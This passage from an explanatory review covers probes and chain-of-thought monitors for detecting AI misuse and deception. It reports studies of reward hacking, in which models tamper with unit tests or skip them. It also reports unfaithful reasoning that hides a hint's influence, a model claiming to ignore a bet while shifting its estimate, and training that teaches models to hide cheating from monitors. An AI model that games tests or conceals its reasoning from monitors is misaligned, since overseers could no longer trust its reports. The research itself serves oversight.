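Here y_j stands for the activations at token j after a small neural network has transformed them. Each v_h is a separate list of weights, called a head. Each head contributes only its highest score in the prompt, so adding harmless tokens can't lower that score.

Using the highest token score can cause more false alarms, though, because every extra token is another chance for an accidental high score. As a compromise, the probe that the team selected for further tests takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. This protects against accidental spikes much as Anthropic's averaging does.

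| Method | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 13.7% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 10.0% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 9.4% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax | 7.8% | 0.4% | 15.3% | 30.5% | 5.35% |
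| Highest ten-token average (selected) | 1.2% | 3.0% | 8.6% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 13.4% | 16.0% | 20.9% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.6% | 13.5% | 2.04% |

The weighted error combines results from all the test sets and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, so plain MultiMax does poorly overall despite missing almost no long attacks. Two other versions of MultiMax flagged 44% and 82% of long harmless prompts. The paper says in one place that attention probes raise too many alarms on long prompts, but in these results the attention probe raised none and missed most of the attacks.

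Google also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the better versions, to search through about 2,500 probe designs. The final design had a weighted error of 2.53%, and both designs the team examined resembled MultiMax. The differences between the best new probes were not statistically significant. Taking maximums may suit this task better than other tasks. McKenzie and colleagues found that focusing on a few high activations was a weakness when judging the stakes of a conversation, probably because stakes depend on the wider context.

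One of the paper's probes had a weighted error of 2.50% in the main results, and both Flash and Pro did better. These results don't support the paper's claim that this probe outperforms all the language models tested. The paper elsewhere calls their performance "comparable", which is fairer, and the probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. Both methods remain vulnerable to deliberate attacks. On prompts that another AI model had rewritten to avoid detection, the selected probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%.

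### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

The selected probe missed half as many long attacks as Flash, the language model, but twice as many attacks spread over several turns. Google's team combined the two in a cascade with two thresholds. The system uses the probe's classification when its score is below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and runs the language model only when the score falls between them.

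Consulting Flash on about 8% of prompts gave a lower error than either method alone. The cascade could also do slightly better than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars for most of these results overlap, so the saving is better supported than the gain in accuracy. Flash was a better second model than the larger Pro at every cost level, even though the team didn't count the cost of the reasoning Pro writes before its verdict.

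Google has since deployed probes against cyber misuse in versions of Gemini that the public uses, and according to the paper, its findings informed this work. The study tested only prompts, so it didn't measure how well a probe would detect harm in Gemini's answers. Some test sets, including the long prompts and the multi-turn conversations, were synthetic, so error rates on real traffic could differ.

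### Probes for deception

A lie can be harder to spot than instructions for making a nerve agent, because it may read exactly like an honest statement. For example, a coding agent might report that all the tests passed when it never ran them. A deception probe is useful if the model's activations differ between honest and dishonest reports even when the text does not. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that methods with access to a model's internal representations are more promising than monitoring from outside.

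Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues built such probes in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). They trained one on true scientific statements, each presented once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. They trained another on short scenarios in which a character had a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. In one of their tests, a model played a trading bot that could trade on inside information, and its manager later asked whether it had any.

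Later tests suggest that how well these probes work depends heavily on the setting. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) evaluated them on other kinds of lies and found that they can fail to generalise. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt eight earlier probes and tested them on 8,916 answers from three language models. Each model answered factual questions, such as whether a film crew staged the 1969 Moon landing, once as a helpful assistant and once in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. A good probe should separate the true answers from the false ones.

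In the first test, each answer followed the instructions that had produced it. Every true answer came after "You are a helpful assistant" and every false one after a description of the character, so a probe could get a perfect score just by recognising the instructions. The researchers then placed both answers after the character's description, so that the instructions no longer gave the answer away. These are the AUROC scores of some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

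| What the training examples contrasted | Original instructions | Character's instructions for both | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Characters with reasons to be honest or to deceive (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Honest or deceptive answers, followed by "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict supplied information | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
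| True or false facts, some with orders to answer wrongly (von Klinski) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions scored below chance when the instructions were the same for both answers. This makes sense, because its training examples differed only in their instructions.

### What a probe learns from its examples

The compliance test helps explain some of these failures. The researchers gave the model simple sums and told it to answer in square brackets. They then showed the probes a correct answer in the wrong brackets, such as (13) for 7 + 6, and a wrong answer in the right brackets, such as [11]. Seven of the eight earlier probes usually ranked the wrong answer as more truthful. The eighth did well on this test, but its direction was reversed in others. Models are trained both to be honest and to follow instructions, so most examples of honest answers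 are also compliant, and a probe trained on them can learn to detect compliance.

von Klinski and colleagues also tested two other properties that often accompany truth. One was how likely the model was to produce the answer, and the other was whether the answer agreed with the beliefs of the character it was playing. Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests.

Their own probe passed all three tests. They had added training examples in which the instructions demanded a false answer, so that truth no longer correlated with compliance or likelihood. They acknowledge that this success is not very surprising, because they designed the training data with the same problems in mind. The probe's results with the role-playing characters are better evidence, since its AUROC was at least 0.90 on all three models. But removing the known shortcuts may leave others. On Gemma 4, the probe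 that uses the question "Did you lie?" did almost perfectly on all three tests but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's instructions.

Probes for things other than deception have the same problem. A probe learns whatever best separates its labelled examples, which may be their topic, their style or the presence of a role-play. If a weapons probe is trained mostly on chemistry questions as harmful examples and small talk as harmless ones, it could learn to detect chemistry. This may partly explain why Anthropic's probe flagged more harmless science than its text classifiers did, although Cunningham and colleagues don't establish the cause. Developers can reduce the risk by including harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones, as Google did with ordinary cybersecurity questions, but they have to anticipate which harmless examples the probe might confuse with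 harmful ones.

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) reports that whole language models trained to detect their own lies, like probes, generalize poorly. The researchers collected about 200,000 examples from 12 settings and trained models to say whether they had just lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies included in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, barely better than asking the untrained model. Training on one kind of false claim of inability helped with another, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. The researchers conclude that surface similarity predicted success better than their categories of lying did. They suggest that methods based on internal representations might do better, though the results with linear probes give limited grounds for optimism.

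### The difficulty of labelling deception

Better training data would need accurate labels, and people can struggle to tell whether a model has deceived anyone. Hopkins and colleagues first assigned labels using simple rules, such as whether a model changed its answer under pressure. When they had GPT-5 check the labels using the full background, about a quarter changed. In one category, which tested whether models judge a statement differently when it appears to be their own, 46% of the labels were unstable.

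*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack the clear examples needed to show that a deception detector works. Chughtai had also worked on the Goldowsky-Dill probes. The paper covers strategic deception, defined as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve something. This excludes honest mistakes, such as the agent's in the disk-space case.

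Some misleading behaviour involves no strategy. A stick insect misleads predators without planning to, and a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may only be producing a learned response. Smith and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a model summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured groups more critically. It may have planned to hide its reasons from the monitor, or it may have picked up a habit of harsher wording. A deception detector should raise an alarm in the first case but arguably not in the second, even though the summaries could be the same in both.

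Role-play can also make it hard to tell whether a model is lying. One widely used test casts the model as a secret agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks it about a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a false assurance, but it also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. When researchers asked it who had probably written prompts from this test, AI safety researchers were among its most common guesses. It is therefore unclear whether the model was lying or playing a part, as an actor does on stage.

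A prompt may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. In the secret agent test and others like it, by contrast, asking the model to stop role-playing almost always worked. If Gemini did believe it was Qwen, its claim was false but honest, and a researcher who called it a lie would be training the probe on a wrong label.

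Some researchers try to avoid questions about intent by looking only for statements that a model believes to be false. Von Klinski and colleagues do this by comparing each statement with the model's answers in its ordinary role as an assistant. By that standard, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says the Earth is flat, even if the user asked for the performance. This makes labelling much easier and helps anyone who wants to catch falsehoods whatever their cause, but it doesn't show that the probe would detect a model pursuing a hidden goal. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective* notes a similar limitation in a lie-detection contest, where a judge could often identify the lies by checking facts, without understanding the model's goals.

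Even perfect labels might not be enough, because a linear probe also needs deception to produce similar activations from case to case. Smith and colleagues expect simple kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms, with no common signal for a probe to find. They accept that a probe trained on simple cases could work on strategic ones, but argue that nobody can currently test whether it does, and that a company would want good evidence before pausing a model's deployment because of a probe's score.

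A model's written reasoning can provide more reliable labels, since it sometimes includes an explicit plan to mislead someone. Smith and colleagues consider such labels sound for current models, which still need to write out their reasoning to carry out complicated deception. However, this method labels deception as honest whenever the plan is not written down. A probe that did well on such examples might have learned to detect only the words a model uses to describe its plan, which a chain-of-thought monitor could find without access to activations.

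## Monitors that read a model's chain of thought

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain-of-thought monitor as an automated system that reads what a model writes before it answers or acts, along with other relevant information, and flags anything suspicious or potentially harmful. The paper, written by a group that includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, recommends using such monitors alongside other safety methods.

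### What the monitor reads and returns

The monitor is usually a general-purpose language model given written instructions. Software sends it the task, the monitored model's chain of thought and actions so far, and a specific question, such as whether the model tried to pass a test without doing the work. The monitor returns a verdict or a score, sometimes with supporting evidence. As with a classifier, the developer chooses the score at which the system acts.

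The monitor in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looked for reward hacking, or scoring well on a task without doing what its designers intended. It read the model's input, reasoning and final answer, and gave a verdict, a description of the suspected trick, supporting evidence and a confidence level. The researchers ran it on three examples from each of 16 points in the model's training. They then used a fixed rule to date the start of the hacking to the earliest suspicious point with support from later points.

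A monitor's answer depends heavily on how the question is worded. In the disk-space case, where an agent deleted another team's folder by mistake, a monitor should answer no if asked whether the agent meant to deceive anyone, but yes if asked whether the agent deleted anything without checking who owned it. A developer could ask more broadly whether the agent did anything harmful, but that would leave the monitor to determine what counts as harm.

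Researchers often make the monitor's job easier than it would be in practice. Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, told their monitor exactly which influence on the model to look for. They found 88% agreement between its verdicts and those of people on 120 cases. For Anthropic's models, the monitor received only a summary of the reasoning, because the company does not give outsiders the full text.

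### Catching reward hacking

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a test of such a monitor on a model that was still being trained to program through reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, and whatever led to a high score is strengthened. For each task, the model was given a partly written code repository and had to make all the unit tests pass, which are small programs that check whether other code works. The model alternated between writing out its reasoning and taking actions such as opening or editing files.

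A model can make tests pass by finishing the code or by tampering with the tests. In one example, the model wrote that it would skip all the tests because a component was missing, then made the edit. During training, the model found two hacks that worked in nearly every environment, and each spread until the team noticed it and fixed the bug that allowed it.

The monitor was GPT-4o with a simple prompt. One version received only the model's actions, such as its commands and changes to the code. The other also received the chain of thought, and its recall (true positive rate) was much higher. The action-only monitor caught almost nothing that the other missed. OpenAI's chart counts only hacks that at least one of the monitors caught, so it doesn't show how many both missed.

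The reasoning probably helped so much because a bug planted in 10,000 lines of new code could take a skilled reviewer days to find, while a phrase like "Let's hack" in the model's reasoning is easy to spot. But the result depends on how the model was trained. When OpenAI penalised such thoughts during training, the model cheated less often, but the monitor missed nearly all the cheating that remained.

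### Why hard tasks need written working memory

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a chain of thought to be informative. One is that models can't do some tasks without it. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which process each token through a fixed stack of layers. Information can move up the stack and across to later tokens, but not back down. A result from the top layer can reach the bottom layer only if the model writes a token and then reads it back in.

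Suppose a model has 60 layers and a problem takes 200 steps, each of which needs the previous step's result and uses at least one layer. The model can't finish in a single pass, so it has to write down intermediate results and continue from them. Korbak and colleagues describe this as using the chain of thought as working memory.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this argument. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any computation with a fixed number of layers can reach on it, however long the input. If someone deletes a model's chain of thought and asks for the answer, the model has only a fixed number of layers to work with, so its accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, however it was trained.

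The researchers tested this on a puzzle similar to tracking five cups through a long series of rearrangements. There are 60 possible final orders, so guessing succeeds about 1.7% of the time. Without a chain of thought, the best possible accuracy on long enough inputs is no better than guessing. Small models that wrote down the order after each rearrangement solved every length tested, up to 128. When the researchers erased that text, accuracy fell to chance. Models trained without a chain of thought solved short inputs, and those with more layers solved longer ones.

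On the mathematics tests MATH-500 and AIME, erasing the chain of thought lowered open models' scores by 52 to 82 percentage points. Nobody knows the best score a model could get on these tests without a chain of thought, so a model trained to answer immediately might lose less. The theorem also doesn't require the text to be readable, so models could in principle use words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues think this is unlikely by default, because models first learn to write by predicting human text and tend to keep using words as people do.

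The argument is much weaker on easy tasks. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared MMLU, where most questions require only recall, with GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of the GPQA science questions. They trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations partway through its reasoning. They also gave a monitor the reasoning text up to the same point and asked whether the model had settled on an answer.

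On MMLU, the probes could often predict the answer almost from the start, long before the monitor could find it in the text. The researchers call such reasoning performative, because the model keeps writing as if it were still working the answer out. They measured this by comparing how quickly the two methods improved as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference was 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, where both methods improved at about the same rate. For gpt-oss-120b, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so some of its reasoning on GPQA-Diamond's hard questions may have been performative too.

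How easy a task is also depends on the model. The probes could generally predict the answer earlier in larger versions of DeepSeek-R1. A more capable model might not need to write down its reasoning on tasks where today's models must.

### How much a model could do without writing

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a way to estimate how much a model can work out between one readable token and the next. They break the computation into simple operations and find the longest sequence in which each operation depends on the one before. Operations that can happen at the same time don't add to the length. For example, a computer can add eight numbers in three rounds by adding four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one.

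Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use slightly different counting rules and give this approximation for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the number of activations per layer for each token, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 60 layers and 8,192 activations per layer, processing a text of 131,072 tokens, has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the activations per layer raises this only to 5,400. Developers can therefore make models much wider without greatly increasing how much sequential work the models can do unseen.

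Some newer designs pass activations directly from one reasoning step to the next instead of converting them into words. This multiplies depth by the number of steps, so 1,000 such steps would take the example model from 5,160 to more than five million. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with a written chain of thought whose depth exceeds 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. They quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, although Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than its predecessors'.

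Low depth doesn't guarantee that a monitor will understand a model's chain of thought. Sheffield and colleagues count a chain of thought as readable even if later training has garbled it, so that developers can calculate depth before they train a model. The measure helps developers decide which designs to avoid, but they still need to test whether monitors work on the finished model.

### What models write without needing to

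The other reason is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. The coding model probably didn't need to write "Let's hack" to edit a test. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of monitoring's success so far comes from this tendency and how much from necessity. The difference matters because training could remove a habit more easily than a limit on computation.

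Reinforcement learning may help preserve models' habit of writing down their plans, because developers usually reward the final answer and leave the reasoning ungraded. A model can therefore write a plan in its reasoning that it would be penalised for showing to a user. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) adds that current models often fail to leave information out of their reasoning even when told to.

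Duzan and Stickland's experiments show how much this habit varies. They gave seven reasoning models a task, added an irrelevant detail that could sway the answer, and checked whether the answer changed. In one task, a user who wanted help choosing a flight mentioned that people had criticised one airline's labour practices. In another version, the user told the model to act on the detail and conceal that it had. The percentages below are the share of swayed cases in which a monitor detected the influence.

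| Task | Influence | Detected when the user gave an instruction | Detected without an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices | A passing remark | 62% | 16% |
| Ratings of essays, job applicants, patients and creative writing | An irrelevant detail | 68% | 57% |
| Difficult multiple-choice questions | Correct answers always in the same position in the examples | 60% | 5% on average for six models, 75% for the seventh |
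| Choosing a code library | A passing remark | 94% | 93% |

In most of these tasks, models were easier to catch when they had been told to hide something. The instruction tended to show up in their reasoning, whereas a passing remark could influence the answer without appearing there. Tests in which researchers instruct a model to misbehave may therefore make monitoring look more reliable than it would be in ordinary use.

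The coding result shows that the tendency can be strong even on an easy step. Changing libraries because of a colleague's preference takes little reasoning, but the models nearly always mentioned the preference. They mentioned their reason for changing flights much less often. The experiments don't establish what causes the difference.

Duzan and Stickland also made some of the everyday choices harder. They took a fact they had stated outright, such as that an airline's parent company had broken wage laws, and split it into a chain of companies and contractors. They scattered the links through the prompt, so a model had to trace the chain before the fact could affect its choice. Detection rose from 12% to 51% on the same set of remarks. This supports the necessity argument, but the monitor still missed about half of the cases. Most models had to write something down only when the chain reached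 six links, and Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models only when it reached 15.

### Measuring monitorability

*Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) introduced 13 evaluations of three kinds, covering 24 environments, to track whether OpenAI's models were becoming easier or harder to monitor.

An intervention evaluation changes something in the prompt or environment, such as by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, and tests whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the model's behaviour. A process evaluation uses a task with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of two theorems. Experts list the solutions in advance, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In an outcome-property evaluation, the monitor has to predict something that researchers can check in the result, such as whether a program cheats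 on its tests. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses six of OpenAI's evaluations and gives the monitor the chain of thought and some background, but not the final answer.

The main score, called g-mean², is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains. The true negative rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor leaves unflagged, or one minus the false positive rate:

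g-mean² = TPR × TNR

Suppose a hint changes a model's answer in 100 runs and has no effect in another 100. A monitor flags 80 of the first group and 10 of the second. Its true positive rate is 0.8 and its true negative rate is 0.9, so its score, the product of the two, is 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25. Some papers instead report the square root of the product, which would be 0.85 here.

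The score doesn't depend on how common misbehaviour is, so it is useful for comparing models but less useful for predicting the number of false alarms. If only 10 of 1,000 runs involved misbehaviour, the same monitor would catch 8 of them and raise 99 false alarms.

In intervention evaluations, a model may also give the hinted answer for reasons other than the hint. Suppose it picks answer B in 6 of 30 runs without a hint and in 24 of 30 with a hint for B. The hint probably accounts for about 18 of those 24 answers, and a perfect monitor would not flag the other six. Researchers therefore have to compare many runs with and without the hint.

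Another developer's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses OpenAI's public evaluations. It describes taking 30 responses with the intervention and 30 without, then using one set of responses to select questions and another to calculate the score. Using the same responses for both would exaggerate the intervention's effect, because questions on which it appeared to work by chance would be more likely to be selected.

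*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) takes a simpler approach, using a language model to grade chains of thought on legibility (whether a person could follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether it contained everything a person would need to reach the same answer). Several leading models received high grades on difficult benchmarks. The method doesn't require researchers to arrange any misbehaviour, but it measures how models write by default, not whether they could deliberately mislead a monitor.

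### Longer reasoning, reinforcement learning and model size

OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models were "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so." Duzan and Stickland put the overall g-mean², the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate, at roughly 0.7 to 0.8 across OpenAI's suite. If the two rates were equal, each would be about 84% to 89%. Monitors did very poorly on the suite's Scruples task, which tests whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is telling users what they want to hear. On Duzan and Stickland's own tasks, when the influence came without an instruction, the scores were 0.16 for everyday choices, 0.49 for ratings, 0.18 for multiple-choice questions and 0.81 for coding.

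Monitors that read the chain of thought did much better in almost every setting than monitors that read only actions and answers. Monitors also did better when they were larger models or could reason for longer. The extra reasoning helped more when monitors could read the chain of thought, which is encouraging for developers who want a weaker, trusted model to supervise a stronger one.

Models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. This fits the working-memory argument, though longer texts also give a model more chances to mention something by habit. To get more text, OpenAI asked models follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" while the original reasoning was still in context. This made models easier to monitor, especially those that had reasoned only briefly. Reading the new chain of thought helped more than reading only the reply, so the replies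 left out information that the reasoning contained.

Reinforcement learning harmed monitorability less than some researchers had feared. It could reduce monitorability by rewarding shorter reasoning or by making a model avoid lines of thought that tend to end in low-scoring answers, but in the two large training runs that OpenAI examined, monitorability rose early and then changed little. Two runs are a small sample, and OpenAI does not rule out a decline with much more training.

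Model size had a less favourable effect. A larger model does more computation for each token and may be able to keep more of its reasoning in its activations. OpenAI trained a family of models with initial training compute that varied by a factor of 100, gave each the same kind of reinforcement learning, and compared them at equal levels of ability. It found that a company could often replace a large model that reasons little with a smaller one that reasons more, and get similar ability with better monitorability.

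That choice has a drawback, which OpenAI calls the monitorability tax. The smaller model may need more computing power to produce its longer reasoning and may still be slightly less capable. It could take longer to answer, a delay the comparison did not include. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend, so the results are better evidence that the trade-off exists than of its exact size.

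### What the text reveals and what it leaves out

Chain-of-thought monitors are best at finding plans and stated intentions. Korbak and colleagues cite a model whose reasoning showed that it was transferring money because a website had told it to. The website's instruction was a prompt injection, so a filter on the user's request would not have caught it. They also cite cases in which a model's reasoning showed it pretending to share its developers' goals before it had done anything harmful.

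A model's chain of thought can also show that it suspects it is being tested. This gives developers reason to be cautious about the test result, since the model may behave differently with real users. The reasoning can reveal more ordinary problems too, such as a task the model failed only because the testing software was broken.

An influence that the model never mentions is much harder to find. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all the giraffes in the world. They also told the models in the prompt that the user had made a bet and would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause if it fell on the other.

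In one run, the money would go to the good cause only if Claude Opus 4.6 gave an estimate below 40 million. The estimates in a summary of its reasoning fell from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million. The summary also included repeated statements that the model was ignoring the bet and giving an honest answer. Qwen models, by contrast, often wrote openly that they were aiming for the good cause.

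A suspicious monitor might notice that Claude kept revising its estimate until it crossed the threshold. But each revision could have been reasonable on its own, and anyone taking the text at face value would conclude that the bet made no difference. Betley and colleagues established the bias by running the question many times, sometimes with the good cause above the threshold and sometimes with it below. A monitor that reads one conversation at a time can't make that comparison.

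The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, concludes in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that chain-of-thought monitoring works best against harms that require complex reasoning and will fail to catch those that don't. Korbak and colleagues expect many of the most severe risks, such as sabotage that has to avoid detection over a long period, to require such reasoning. They leave open whether all serious harms do, especially as people give AI systems more high-stakes work.

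The disk-space agent had no harmful plan for a monitor to find. It could delete a folder with a single command, without writing anything about who owned the data.

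## What makes a chain of thought less informative

A chain of thought is faithful if it reports the factors that produced the model's answer. Researchers can't observe most of those factors directly, so they usually plant one and check whether the model mentions it.

### Hints that models use without mentioning

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind in 2025. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A, or made-up metadata that listed the answer. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had presumably influenced it, so a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint.

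Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so the models weren't omitting the hint just to be brief. Chen and colleagues also studied reinforcement learning that led models to rely on hints more, and the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

How often models mention a hint varies widely with the model and the kind of hint. Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, using the same six kinds of hints, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Models were least likely to mention a hint that looked like their own earlier answer (35.5%).

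The rates also depend on how researchers measure them. In a similar test reported in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025), DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 39% in Chen and colleagues' test. Young classified the same 10,276 answers by three methods and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A figure such as 25% is therefore a result for one set of hints and one way of judging, not a fixed property of the model.

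Two comparisons are more encouraging for monitoring. Chua and Evans found that a DeepSeek model without reasoning training described the cue only 7% of the time, far less often than the reasoning models did. Young searched for keywords related to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. He suggests that models recognise the hint and then suppress it in the answer. The search doesn't establish this, because a keyword can appear without any admission that the hint mattered, and answers may contain fewer keywords because they are shorter. The difference is still a good reason for a monitor to read the reasoning.

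Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it in ordinary benchmark questions by checking for contradictions. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, with a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be the real reason for the answer. Reasoning models contradicted themselves this way less than other models, but still did so.

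### Unfaithful reasoning can still reveal what a model did

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (August 2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues that a monitor may not need a faithful account of the model's reasoning. METR treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad and asks whether a reader could work out from it what the model was doing.

METR illustrates the difference with a hypothetical model that is given a hard problem and the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. It misstates where the sum came from, but it writes out every step of the calculation, and a monitor would easily notice that something was wrong.

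METR first repeated Anthropic's test and got nearly the same results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It then replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems whose whole-number answers models could not easily guess, and used only problems that the model had failed all ten times. It also wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and measured how often the model could work out the answer with each clue without writing any reasoning. The three of Anthropic's clues that METR reused were trivial by this measure, so the models had no need to write about them.

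When the models did need to reason about the clue, they almost always showed that reasoning in the chain of thought. In 21,272 such runs, METR found only three in which a model may have neither mentioned the clue nor shown the steps for solving it.

METR also gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and asked it whether the model had used one. o3's true positive rate was 99.3% overall and about 99% even on trivial clues. Its overall false positive rate was 3.8%. A correct answer to a very hard problem presumably looks suspicious when the reasoning contains no real solution, whether or not the model mentions a clue. The overall rates correspond to a g-mean² of about 0.96, well above the 0.7 to 0.8 for OpenAI's broader set of tests.

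However, METR had made detection easier in some ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR used an unusual prompt to make models rely on them, which may also have made models mention them more. METR also tried instructing models to obscure their reasoning, but modest efforts made little difference.

Whether the model needed the influence to reach its answer matters more. METR's models could not have found the answer without the clue, whereas there can be many good reasons to choose either airline for a flight. Duzan and Stickland's monitor usually failed to notice when a passing remark swayed such a choice. METR's results therefore suggest that monitors can catch a model taking a shortcut it needs, but they are much weaker evidence that monitors can catch small biases in choices the model could justify anyway.

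### Training a model against its monitor

Penalising a model when a monitor finds it planning to cheat can make its chain of thought less informative. In the coding experiment by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, this penalty reduced cheating, but the monitor then missed nearly all the cheating that remained.

Penalizing suspicious reasoning can reward a model for hiding its cheating. Suppose a model earns 1 point when all the tests pass and loses 0.8 if the monitor flags its reasoning. An honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time, so it earns 0.3 on average. Cheating openly earns 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, while cheating without writing anything suspicious earns 1.

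At first, the model rarely cheats without writing about it, so penalising the cheating that a monitor finds in its reasoning mostly pushes it towards honest attempts. But when it cheats with innocent-looking reasoning, it gets the highest score available, and training strengthens whatever produced that score. Training can therefore remove the evidence from the reasoning while the cheating continues, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

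OpenAI therefore tries not to grade its models' reasoning at all. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, sets out this policy and argues that if training rewards only the outcome, it does not directly push the model to keep bad ideas out of its chain of thought. According to Pachocki, OpenAI also hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from users mainly to protect that reasoning from such pressure over the long term. A company that showed customers the raw reasoning would probably want it to be polite and accurate, and would have to train it for that.

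Under a policy of not training against the chain of thought, a developer who reads "Let's hack" in a model's reasoning can fix the faulty test or penalise the edit to the code, but shouldn't penalise the sentence. The policy also requires careful engineering, because the same model produces the reasoning and the answer, and both can easily reach the same grader. Anthropic has disclosed in a risk report that it accidentally applied training pressure to its models' reasoning. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI is "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct grading of the chain of thought, which is weaker than saying that there was none.

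Indirect pressure is harder to avoid than direct pressure, and Korbak lists it as a separate threat. The same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, so a model that learns to leave certain things out of its answers could start leaving them out of its reasoning too. Pachocki describes a related problem with agents, whose reasoning is increasingly mixed with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning unsupervised.

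### Control over the text

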